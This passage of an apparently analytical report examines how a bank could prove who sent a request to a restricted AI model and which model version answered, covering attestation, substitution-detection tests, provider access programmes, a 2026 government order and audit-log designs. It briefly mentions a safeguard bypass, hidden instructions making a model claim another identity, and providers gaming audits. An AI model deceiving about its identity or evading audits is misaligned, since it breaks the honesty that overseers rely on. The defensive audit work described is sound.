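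The lists are also only as complete as the information that publishers supply. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million models on Hugging Face and found that publishers had declared training datasets in the site's metadata for 7.1% of them. Publishers named a base model for only 29.6%, though some of the others were presumably trained from scratch.

### When the provider keeps the model

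None of these checks works for the restricted model, because the bank has no file to hash. It sends a model name and receives text. The name is often an alias for the provider's current version of the model, and the provider can later switch it to a newer one. If the provider does this without notice, the same name in the bank's log refers to different versions before and after the change. Many providers also offer dated names that should always refer to one version. Kainan and Hershman's log format has separate fields for the name of the model requested and the name of the model actually used. Both fields are optional and qualified "if known", whereas the name and version of the agent's own software are mandatory.

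A different model may also answer without any change to the alias. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes providers' incentives to replace an expensive model with a smaller one, or with a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. A provider may also reroute requests when a model is overloaded. Rerouting could matter more to the investigator than a change of version, because if an ordinary model answered the request at 14:03:07, the analyst asked for the restricted model but never received its help.

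Four kinds of evidence could tie an answer to a model.

| Evidence | What it requires | What it could establish about the answer at 14:03:07 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The provider signs each reply with the version's name | The provider committed itself to that version |
| Hardware attestation | Suitable hardware, and a hash of the model taken as it loads | A machine with that model loaded was bound to this reply |
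| Statistical test | Many answers and, for the strongest tests, a copy of the model | Whether other models probably wrote some of a batch of answers |
| Proof of inference | The provider computes a proof for each reply | A fixed set of weights produced this reply |

### Signed statements and attested machines

The signed statement adds the least overhead of these, since it requires one signature per reply. It should cover the hashes of the request and the reply, the dated version and the time, so that nobody can attach it to another exchange. The provider could not then plausibly tell the investigator that a different version had answered. But the provider's own software fills in the version, so if a router switches models without updating that field, the statement will be false even though its signature is valid.

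Hardware attestation adds evidence from a component that the provider did not make. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) builds on RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures), an architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force. Under RATS, the serving machine produces signed evidence about its state. A separate verifier compares this evidence with known good values and with the hardware maker's statements about its chips, then reports the result to the party that relies on it, here the bank. A related standard, the Entity Attestation Token, defines a common format for the evidence and the results.

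In Sokolov's design, the measurements come from a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that accumulates hashes of the components a machine loads. The model's hash goes into one of the chip's registers. After the AI agent acts, the verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip then signs its registers together with that number and a hash of the recorded outcome, which binds the outcome to the machine's state.

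Sokolov ran four cases. The verifier accepted the evidence when it had the expected model hash and a fresh number. When Sokolov changed the model's hash, the signature stayed valid but the registers no longer matched, and the verifier reported a discrepancy. It classed a replayed signature as expired, and it rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine signature.

The chip was emulated in software and the model's hash was a placeholder, so the experiment shows that the protocol works but not how well real hardware resists attack or how much using it slows a model down. A working system would have to hash the actual weights as they load, which Gan and Ghodsi's method could make fast enough to do routinely. The bank could check the hash without having the weights, by comparing it with a signed list of hashes that the provider published for each version. Model signing would therefore be useful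 even for a model that never leaves the provider. The bank would still have to trust the chip's maker, the verifier and the provider's list. Binding a reply to a machine also does not prove that the model on that machine generated it, unless the verifier has checked the software that passes text between the model and the chip.

### Testing the answers

Statistical tests don't require the provider's cooperation, but simple ones are weak. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized copies. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. In an earlier study, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% when telling entirely different models apart. Asking a model to identify itself worked no better. Models often named their developer, but they reliably answered fewer than 5% of questions about their size or precision,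 and a hidden instruction could make a model claim to be another one. Providers can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a stronger test for anyone who has a copy of the claimed model. The tester runs each answer through the copy and records the probability it gave to every token (a word or part of a word) that appeared. The surprisal of a token, *s*, is the negative logarithm of this probability, so unlikely tokens score high. Some surprise is normal, because models choose among likely tokens partly at random. The test therefore subtracts the surprisal that the copy would expect at that point, *H*, and divides the total by its standard deviation, using the variance *σ*² at each token:

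z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

An answer that the claimed model wrote should score near zero, while answers from other models often score much higher. The comparison is complicated because honest providers choose their own settings and rarely document them. One of these settings, temperature, controls how random the answers are and shifts all the scores together. The test therefore finds the single temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the provider if this count is higher than the genuine model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

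Mei and colleagues tried this with 200 requests at a time on 26 services that appeared to be honest. The highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9%. When they replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the test raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in usage charges and used two to eight minutes of GPU time.

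The test did much worse at distinguishing one version of a model from the next, which is what an audit trail most often needs. The hardest substitute to detect for Qwen3.8-27B was its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the test caught the older model at most 7% of the time, even when that model had written a quarter of the answers. In 79% to 99% of audits, the test also flagged a service that adds its own instructions to every request, though the service may well have been running the right model.

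This kind of test cannot establish which model wrote a single answer either. Depending on the model and settings, five to eight of 200 answers could score high without triggering an alarm. A high score for the answer at 14:03:07 would therefore be weak evidence that another model wrote it. The bank cannot compute the score anyway, because it has no copy of the restricted model.

In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid that requirement by involving an outside auditor and the provider. Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside each answer. The auditor assigns each model a secret set of words, and an add-on to the model makes its summaries use those words slightly more often. Later, the auditor checks whether the word counts in a summary fit the model the provider named. At the bank,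 the auditor could do this without seeing the weights or the provider's logs. But the method checks only the summary, so it could miss a provider generating the summary with one model and the answer with another. It also defines a model by its family and size, so two dated versions of the restricted model might count as the same one.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference would show which model produced an individual answer. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. For each reply, it then computes a proof that these weights, given this request, produced this output. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the provider's hardware or staff. If the model picks tokens at random, the proof also has to cover the random choices.

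The obstacle is overhead, which Cai and colleagues describe as substantial for large language models. They consider protected hardware to have lower overhead, though it ties the provider to particular equipment. Mei and colleagues also cite methods that verify a model's computations with the provider's cooperation, despite small numerical differences between runs. Even a perfect proof identifies a set of weights and not a product name, so the bank would still need the provider's signed statement that it sells those weights under that name.

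### What the bank could prove about the version

Suppose the gateway requested the restricted model by its alias on 2 June 2026, and the provider had begun moving that alias to a new version the day before. The gateway's log and the cloud platform's log independently support the claim that the bank requested the restricted model at 14:03:07, but neither shows which version handled the request. The provider's release notes would make the new version likely, but the old version could have handled the request if the provider moved its customers over gradually.

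Requesting a dated version would remove the ambiguity about what the bank asked for. To show what the bank received, the gateway should also store the version named in each reply, if there is one, and the bank could ask for signed replies in its contract. Signed replies matter most under zero data retention, when the bank may hold the only copy of the text that fits the signature. The gateway should check each signature on arrival. If the cloud platform has altered the reply, the hash will not match, and the cause is easier to find on the same day than six months later.

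The bank could also send the same prompts every day and watch for shifts in the answers. A sudden shift on 1 June would suggest that something had changed, but the cause could be a new version, different settings or a new hidden instruction.

The bank can prove much more about the software it runs itself. For the screening model, it can combine the vendor's signed list of files, the gateway's log of the hash it loaded, and the entry showing that this gateway handled the request. It could do the same for the gateway's program if the gateway's vendor signs its releases. The vendor's signature is independent evidence of where the files came from, but the gateway itself records what it loaded, so an investigator who doubts the gateway's operator would want hardware attestation there too.

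For the restricted model, whether the investigator can identify the version depends on what the provider kept or signed. If the provider's log includes a dated version for the request, the bank can identify the version but has to trust the provider's record. If the log includes only the alias and nobody signed the reply, the investigator should report that the version can't be determined because the provider's mapping from alias to version for that request is missing.

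## Comparing access rules with what identity and provenance systems supply

Even if the bank could prove that the analyst sent the request at 14:03:07 and that a known version of the restricted model answered it, the investigator would still need to know whether the model's access rules permitted the request. In 2026 such rules came from a US government order, the model providers' own programmes and European law. Many of these rules depend on facts that no login token or signed file contains.

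### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after the analyst's request, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

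Anthropic's statement that day gave its reason as "to ensure compliance" and did not mention any difficulty in sorting users by nationality. That explanation came from the press. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*, for example, reported that the company had no way of applying the rule at that moment. Anthropic confirmed this on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This leaves open whether Anthropic could have sorted its users if given a few weeks.

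On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. A provider can apply that kind of permission with its existing account records, because each customer account belongs to an organisation. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

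Better identity checks at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic was introducing checks that accepted a driving licence or a passport, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* judged them unlikely to bring the model back. Many countries issue driving licences to foreigners, so a licence does not establish nationality. Checking the account holder also provides no information about, for example, 200 analysts who share a gateway.

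The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the order could cover indirect use through internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that sends prompts to a controlled model. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that companies work out which users, business units and countries had access, check model aliases and fallback settings, and keep records of when access stopped and which model replaced the suspended one. At a bank like the one in the example, the personnel office may know an analyst's nationality, the gateway records the account, and the provider may know only which gateway sent the prompt. Answering the government's question would require combining all three sets of records.

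### Anthropic's tiers and seats

Anthropic relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards on some of its models for security professionals it has verified through its Cyber Verification Program. The program had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic introduced three tiers. The last column below gives the rules for customers who use Anthropic's own developer console.

| Tier | Work it covers | Approved users | API keys |
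|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Must expire within seven days; not allowed after 15 December 2026 |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Up to 75 | Must be off |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | Must be off |

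The caps limit the number of people, and every administrator of the organisation counts towards them. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose special access until the number falls. An analyst's permission at 14:03:07 could therefore depend on whether an administrator in another department had just added a seventy-sixth person.

Anthropic recommends replacing API keys with workload identity federation, but if the program identified this way is a gateway, the provider still cannot count the people using it. The bank would have to enforce the cap of 75 itself and keep evidence that it had done so.

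For the two higher tiers, customers may add only members of the team named in the application. An in-house team that applies for Red Team Access must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. An investigator would want to see these approvals, but the customer keeps them.

Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the programme so that it can watch for misuse, but organisations with an exemption may use zero data retention for internal work. By default, the programme also requires that people can review automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support this review, so only customers with an exemption can use the programme there. A bank that reaches the model through a cloud platform may therefore face different rules from one that connects directly.

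Anthropic's approval covers work on the customer's own code, products and infrastructure, and the customer's independent bug hunting. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves. To show that it followed these rules, a firm would need to record which client each request was for.

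### OpenAI's credentials and passkeys

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of its Daybreak suite of security products. The *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* defines "approved access credentials" as the customer's organisation number, its API keys and the specific user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The customer may give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need. It is responsible for everything done under those credentials and must report suspected misuse immediately. If a use that breaks the terms leads to a third-party claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. OpenAI can therefore hold the bank responsible for the request at 14:03:07 without learning the analyst's name.

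OpenAI also tightened its login rules during the year. In *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), it told individual members to turn on stronger account protection from 1 June, but allowed organisations to attest instead that their own single sign-on resists phishing. From 1 September, individual members needed a passkey stored on a physical device, or their accounts would return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A passkey is a cryptographic credential that replaces a password, and keeping it on a device makes it much harder to steal.

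The passkey and the identity check when members join both strengthen the link between person and account, but neither records what the person later asks a model. A passkey also cannot show where its holder lives or who employs them. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, OpenAI was tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions at the same time. Enforcing them requires evidence other than a passkey.

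After approval, an administrator must still enable the special access for a user or project, and on many models the user or program must then select it for each request, according to OpenAI's guide to Daybreak. In the API, the selection is a field called `access_programs.cyber`, and in the Codex app it is a switch that is off by default. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs separate approval, and API requests to it must come from approved network addresses.

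Two requests from the same analyst to the same model, a minute apart, can therefore run under different safeguards. If the bank's log records only the account and the model, an investigator cannot tell which request used the special access.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act regulates logs directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system operates. For most high-risk systems, the article does not specify which fields the logs must contain.

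The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Its logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Even then, the log need not identify the person who started the search, unless that person also verified the result.

Under Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Article 26(6) requires banks and other financial institutions that must keep records under financial services law to include the logs in those records. Each company is responsible only for the logs it controls, and none of these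 articles requires logs from different companies to share an identifier. Six months is also short for the bank's case, because a log from 2 June kept only for the minimum period could be deleted on 2 December, around the time the investigator arrived.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An analyst's search for software flaws probably isn't a high-risk use in any case.

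The appliedAI Institute expects a draft standard on AI system logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, to give companies more concrete guidance. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### An honest bank with valid signatures

Suppose nobody at the bank shared a password or stole a session, and the analyst's login record, the scanning agent's token and the signed provenance for the bank's own software are all genuine. The provider has also signed a statement naming the dated version of the restricted model that produced the reply. The investigator checks all of this and finds nothing wrong.

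The investigator still cannot say who sent the request. The token shows that the agent could have sent one at 14:03:07, but not that it did. The provider's statement shows that the model answered a request from the bank's account, but does not identify the analyst. Only the gateway's log can connect these two records, and neither the login system nor the provenance system creates that log.

Koch (2026) gives a general reason for this in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*. In Koch's proposed design for AI-assisted engineering, each source of evidence has a fixed list of properties it can establish, and the system rejects any claim beyond that list. A signed build record can establish how a file was produced, but not that a person with the right authority approved its use. An authentic signed approval can still refer to an earlier policy or version of the file. Koch has not shown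 that the full design works in production, but the principle also applies to the bank's records.

### Matching entries by time

If the gateway logs an analyst's name with each request but shares no request identifier with the provider, the investigator has to match the gateway's log to the provider's by time.

Call the true time of the request *T*. The provider's clock shows *T* + *a* and the gateway's shows *T* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the errors of the two clocks. If each clock can be wrong by up to 2 seconds in either direction, the two times can differ by up to 4 seconds:

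|*b* − *a*| ≤ 2 + 2 = 4 seconds

For a provider entry at 14:03:07, the matching gateway entry could therefore have any timestamp from 14:03:03 to 14:03:11. If the gateway sends 5 requests a second, this 8-second window contains about 40 requests. If the bank's 200 analysts all use the gateway equally often, those requests would come from about 36 different analysts.

If the gateway records a request's arrival time and the screening model then holds the request for up to 3 seconds, the window grows to 11 seconds and covers about 55 requests.

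Other log fields can narrow the search. If only one request in 20 goes to the restricted model, about 2 of the 40 remain, and the investigator may be able to tell them apart by length. The investigator could also compare longer stretches of the two logs. If each clock's error stays nearly constant over an hour, the irregular gaps between requests should line up once the investigator shifts one log by the right amount. This comparison works less well if entries are missing, if the cloud platform resends failed requests, or if an automated job sends requests at regular intervals.

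More accurate clocks reduce the problem but do not remove it. If both clocks are correct to within 10 milliseconds, the window shrinks to 40 milliseconds. If requests arrive at random, at least one other request would still fall inside it about 18% of the time. A request can also take longer than 40 milliseconds to travel from the gateway to the provider.

A shared request identifier avoids all of this. With OpenAI's interface, the gateway can send its own identifier in a header (a labelled line that accompanies a request) called `X-Client-Request-Id`. OpenAI logs this value for supported endpoints, according to its *API Overview*. The customer has to add the header and make each value unique. OpenAI also creates its own identifier for every request and returns it with the response, so a gateway that stores this identifier can join the logs too. If the connection fails before the response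 arrives, only the customer's value is available.

In the bank's case, the cloud platform also has to preserve the identifier. Many systems follow the convention of putting it in a header called `X-Request-ID`, but not all do. Amazon's load balancers, for example, use their own header, according to http.dev, a reference site for web protocols. If an intermediary replaces the identifier without recording both the old and new values, the investigator has to go back to matching records by time.

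### The grant and the purpose

After finding the right entry, the investigator has to establish which permission applied on 2 June. For a customer in Anthropic's programme, the company's current web page would be the wrong source, because the three tiers it describes did not exist until October. Anthropic lets customers download their application and terms, and a dated copy would show what the bank had agreed to. But the bank would need a history of its own settings to show who belonged to the approved workspace that afternoon and whether an administrator had switched the access on.

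The purpose is harder to establish. Suppose the analyst was testing a supplier's defences at the supplier's request. OpenAI allows tests on systems that the customer has explicit permission to test, so the investigator would need the supplier's written consent. Anthropic's standard approval covers the customer's own systems, and its separate approval for external use covers work for the customer's clients. A supplier's systems may not fit either description, so the bank would have to ask Anthropic whether the test was allowed, even if OpenAI's rules permitted it.

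The agent's token would not settle this, because its scope identifies neither a target nor a reason. The gateway could prompt the analyst to enter a purpose and a reference to the supplier's consent before starting the task. The analyst could lie, but the investigator would have a statement made at the time to compare with the text of the request and the supplier's account.

### Nationality and other personal attributes

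OpenID Connect's standard set of user details includes fields such as name, email address and date of birth, but not nationality. The bank and the gateway could agree to add it. A high grade for identity proofing would not supply the user's nationality, because the grade does not include the passport details.

Even a reliable country code might not be enough. The order's wording, as Anthropic published it, does not mention dual nationals or US permanent residents, so the bank would need legal advice before it could classify its staff. It could then send the provider a signed yes-or-no answer for each user, which would reveal less than the user's nationality.

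The scanning agent has no nationality, so the rule would have to apply to the analyst whose authority it used. It might also apply to colleagues who could use the model indirectly through the agent. The delegation token would help identify the analyst, but not the colleagues.

### Refusals and withdrawn permission

If a user's first three versions of a request are refused and the fourth succeeds, the refusals help explain the fourth version's wording. Without a record of them, the fourth request looks innocent. Where the evidence of a refusal appears can depend on what refused the request. If the gateway's screening model stops a request, the provider never sees it. If the provider's safety software blocks it, the gateway may record only an error. If the model itself declines in ordinary text, both logs may show a normal, successful response.

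When Anthropic's safety software blocks a request to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. A useful record would therefore include the model requested, the block and the model that replied. A single block is weak evidence of misuse, because Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to stop many requests that are probably harmless.

Access can also continue after permission ends. OpenAI cancels a revoked API key within a few seconds, but most other changes to a key's access take up to 15 minutes, and some take longer. If the bank had restricted the gateway's key at 13:55, the request at 14:03:07 could still have gone through, even though the bank no longer allowed it. To identify such a case, an investigator needs to know when the bank decided to restrict the key and when the restriction took effect.

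### Missing entries

None of these systems can prove that the records are complete. A signed release of the gateway's software shows which program the bank installed, but not that the program logged every request.

Comparing totals would catch some omissions. If the provider charged the bank for 4,312 requests on 2 June and the gateway's log contained 4,309, three entries would be missing. With a shared identifier, the investigator could find out which three. The comparison would not reveal a request that the analyst sent through a private account, because neither total would include it.

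The table below compares what access rules require with what each system can supply. "Ordinary logs" are those the gateway, cloud platform and provider already keep.

| Fact to establish | A rule that depends on it | Login and delegation | Software provenance | Ordinary logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's account and organisation | OpenAI's approved user IDs | Yes | No | Often only a shared account |
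| Membership of the approved team | Anthropic's Red Team Access | If the bank adds a group or role | No | Rarely |
| Nationality | The June order | If the parties add a field | No | No |
| Model version | The June order, which named two models | No | For models the bank runs itself | Sometimes, on the provider's word |
| That the request took place | All of them | No | No | Yes, with the facts spread over several logs |
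| That two entries concern the same request | Any rule that needs facts from two companies | No | No | With a shared identifier |
| The grant and safeguards in force | OpenAI's setting for each request | A general scope at most | No | If the gateway stores the setting |
| The purpose and the target's consent | Both providers' programmes | No | No | No |
| A refusal | Both providers' bans on misuse | No | No | In part, depending on what refused |
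| Withdrawal of permission | The June order | When a token expires, but not when the bank changes its mind | No | If administrators' changes are in the log |
| That nothing is missing | All of them | No | No | No |

### Contracts and provider logs, or common standards

Contracts and ordinary logs are arguably enough. OpenAI's terms make the bank responsible for everything done under its credentials, with no cap on what it might owe for a breach. That gives the bank a strong reason to control its staff and keep good records. OpenAI can also suspend the bank without knowing which employee was at fault.

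Contracts can also change quickly. Anthropic reorganised its whole programme in October and set a stricter rule on API keys for December, whereas the European Union had to postpone its logging duties, partly because the standards were not ready. Sharing less information between companies also protects employees. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring model training does not.

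But contracts mainly settle who pays for a breach, so they do little to help the investigator identify who acted. They can also create a conflict of interest. The bank holds the only independent record of the analyst's name but would have to pay if that record proved a breach, so it might not search thoroughly for a missing log.

Ansari identifies the same weakness in a survey of 20 ways to govern the use of models after training. The survey finds that 15 already have commercial technology behind them, but that this readiness depends on the cooperation of the organisation that deploys the model. Ansari also observes that identity checks designed for a few large customers are harder to apply to huge numbers of automated requests.

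The case for common standards is strongest for organisations that deal with several providers. A bank in both programmes would have to track workspace seats for Anthropic and a setting on each request for OpenAI, and keep different evidence of purpose for each provider. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes access rules as fragmented and improvised by each company. It argues that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate alone when a government applies pressure.

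In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, also at RUSI, recommend shared names for levels of access and common technical, procedural and contractual controls. They propose that access be no broader or longer than the work requires. They are writing about outside experts who test models for safety, some of whom need deeper access than a bank's analysts do. But the recommendation on time limits also applies easily to the analysts, because a grant of access with a recorded start and end is much simpler to check six months later.

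Companies can agree on shared terms when they have a reason to. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate the severity of jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards). The scale does not cover records of model use.

A standard for such records might not have prevented the June shutdown. It would have helped only if customers had already collected their users' nationalities, and many would have had good reasons not to. A fast, agreed way for a provider to ask its customers a question and receive signed answers would have been more useful, and would also work for attributes nobody has thought of yet.

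A contract and well-kept logs could be enough to identify the account behind a request if a bank connects directly to one provider and stores the request identifier from every response. The bank in the example sends its traffic through a gateway and a cloud platform, so it depends on other companies to preserve the link between request and account. A narrow standard would help most in this case. It could cover the request identifier, a reference to the grant and the version of its terms, the outcome of each request including refusals, and the times when permissions began and ended. Tiers, prices and liability could stay in contracts.

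Most of the technology for this already exists. Koch's review of products, standards and research, which closed in September 2026, found strong components for nearly every part of a comparable problem in engineering, but no public system that combined them all. Under the standard, people would still have to judge purpose. A field in a record can point to the supplier's consent, but someone has to read the letter and ask the supplier whether it is genuine.

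## Choosing the fields of a purpose-built evidence record

An evidence record is a structured, signed record of a use event that a party outside the operator can verify. If the bank's gateway had written one for the request at 14:03:07, the investigator could start from a single document that identifies the analyst, the agents, the access grant and the model, and then check each entry at its source. The AI Act does not specify most of the fields, so the bank would have to choose them. It could borrow from four designs from 2026.

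### Four published designs and how well tested they are

In January, Ojewale and colleagues proposed a life-cycle audit trail that includes individual requests. They also wrote a small open-source Python library that attaches to a common training tool and to a web server. A command-line program lets a manager enter an approval in the same log. An example log shows that the pieces work together, but they report no measurements and name no outside users.

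Sharif (2026) proposes a log format for AI agents in *Agent Audit Trail*, an individual Internet-Draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not adopted or endorsed. In the August revision, Sharif thanks independent implementers who built production code on the March version but does not identify them, so outsiders cannot check how widely the format is used. Sharif estimates that formatting, hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, and that a record with optional fields is up to 2,000 bytes long. A bank that made 4,312 requests in a day would need about nine seconds of computing and up to 9 megabytes of storage, so neither is a good reason to leave fields out.

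Sharif's claims about the AI Act need more caution. The August revision still gives August 2026 as the start date for the logging duties, though the European Union has postponed them. It also maps the Act's "reference database" to the names of the agent and the model, although the term concerns biometric searches.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes an experimental protocol for recording decisions about what an AI system may do. Abak released software that writes and checks the records, and all 54 commands in its release test succeeded. One person outside the project wrote software that produces records for an older version of the protocol, and both of the project's verifiers accepted its output the first time. Another wrote a verifier for the current version that matched the expected results in 17 of 18 cases. That person had been given the expected results in advance, and Abak attributes the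 mismatch to an error in them. Nobody outside the project has yet tested a producer and a verifier for the same version together, and Abak does not claim that anyone has adopted the protocol.

Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, addresses the narrower problem that logs can describe the same action in many different ways. CAVA converts each description into a standard one and hashes it. Wang tested it on 96 scenarios in four kinds of software, for a total of 384 cases, and it scored a perfect 1.000 on all nine measures. Simple text matching scored zero on seven of them. But Wang designed both the system and the test, and the paper describes a paid product built around CAVA. Wang presents the scores as a check on a limited set of examples and lists testing on real records from other companies as a next step.

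### What counts as one event

In Sharif's draft, each step an agent takes is recorded. In one example, a £500 payment takes 1.2 seconds and produces six records, including one for a sanctions check and one for the decision to pay.

Abak uses separate types of record for each stage of an event: the decision to allow something, the instruction, its execution and its observed effect. Any of these can happen without the next. At the bank, a manager might approve the agent's task at 13:40 and the gateway might release the request at 14:03:06, but a network fault could stop it from reaching the provider. A single log entry marked "approved and sent" would not show whether the request arrived.

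One request and its response make a sensible unit for a record. But if the gateway writes nothing until the response arrives, a crash before then leaves no trace of the request. The gateway can avoid this by writing a short opening record before it forwards the request and a full closing record afterwards. An opening record without a closing one shows that the gateway was about to forward a request whose outcome is unknown. Sharif's August revision requires every record to indicate whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action, because a record written afterwards cannot prove that a permission check came first.

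If the gateway resends a failed request, it should keep the shared request identifier and increment an attempt number. Otherwise the provider may count two requests where the bank counts one.

### Naming the person, the organisation, the agent and the grant

Every record in Sharif's format must identify the agent, but a person appears only if someone overrides the agent's action. If the analyst started the scanning agent and never overrode it, the trail would identify the agent but not the analyst. Ojewale and colleagues give each event a single `actor` field, so the gateway could record only the agent or the analyst there.

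Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, solve this by separating `actor` from `on_behalf_of` and adding a list of everyone in the chain of delegation. Their document is also an individual Internet-Draft, and they describe the field names as placeholders. In the bank's case, `actor` would be the scanning agent and `on_behalf_of` would be the analyst.

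The record should include the analyst's identifier and the name of the system that issued it, because "analyst-7f3a" is meaningful only on the bank's login server. It also needs a separate field for the organisation, since an outside vendor may run the gateway and sign its records.

None of the four designs has a dedicated field for an access grant from a model provider. Sharif has an optional reference to the policy behind a decision, and Abak requires a stated basis for each decision. Abak acknowledges that naming a policy does not preserve the version in force at the time. The bank should therefore record the grant's number and a hash of its terms, and keep a copy of those terms. For example, a grant number alone would have been ambiguous after Anthropic's reorganisation in October.

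### Naming the model and its configuration

Ojewale and colleagues include a model identifier in every event. They also record a deployed system's prompt template, sampling settings and available tools when someone changes the system. Sharif requires the agent's software version but makes the model's name optional, which is the wrong priority for a trail of model use. Abak and Wang describe no core field for the model because their designs concern actions and the decisions about them.

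The record needs two model names, the one the gateway requested and the one the provider reported. They can differ if the provider points an alias to a different model or if a less capable model answers after a safety block. If the provider reports no name, the gateway should leave the second field empty. Copying the requested name there would lead readers to think the provider had reported it.

The configuration includes any hidden instructions, the sampling settings and the available tools. Storing a hash of the configuration file keeps the record short, but the bank also has to keep the file. Without the file, an investigator could tell that the configuration changed between two requests but not how. The setting that turns on special cybersecurity access should have its own field, because it determines which safeguards applied.

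### Storing the text, a hash or neither

An investigator who has the full text of a request can judge whether it looks like preparation for an attack. But an archive of every prompt would also contain customer data and details of unpatched flaws. Storing only a hash of each prompt avoids this and lets the investigator confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but the hash is useless if nobody kept a copy. A record with neither the text nor a hash still shows that a request took place, which may be enough for counting users or checking a bill.

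Sharif bans raw text from the record and lets operators keep it in a separate, better-protected store. The library by Ojewale and colleagues records hashes and, if the operator chooses, a short preview. The bank should probably put the hash in the record and the text in a separate encrypted store, especially under zero data retention.

Hashes of short or predictable texts can be reversed, as Abak points out, although Sharif describes a hash of the content as impossible to reverse. The bank can protect such texts by adding a long, secret random value before hashing. It would then have to give the investigator that value and note in the record that the hash includes it. Otherwise anyone who hashed the plain text would get a different result and suspect tampering.

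### Recording refusals, failures and human approvals

Sharif allows five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated to a human. A denial can include a reason code, for example that the agent lacked the required permission. This scheme works well when the gateway blocks a request, but a model's refusal in ordinary text can still look like a success. The record therefore needs one field for the outcome and another for what stopped the request: the gateway, the provider's safety software or the model. The gateway can detect a refusal in ordinary text only by analysing the answer, and it may misclassify some, so the record should label that entry as the gateway's assessment.

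A request can time out even if the provider answered, because the answer can be lost on the way back. Abak's software, which compares related records, reports explicit evidence of failure as a failure and absent evidence as missing.

For human decisions, Ojewale and colleagues define separate events for approvals, temporary exceptions to a rule, and formal statements such as "the evaluation is complete". Each event records who decided, why, what the decision covers and any conditions. The record of a request can then refer to an approval instead of repeating it.

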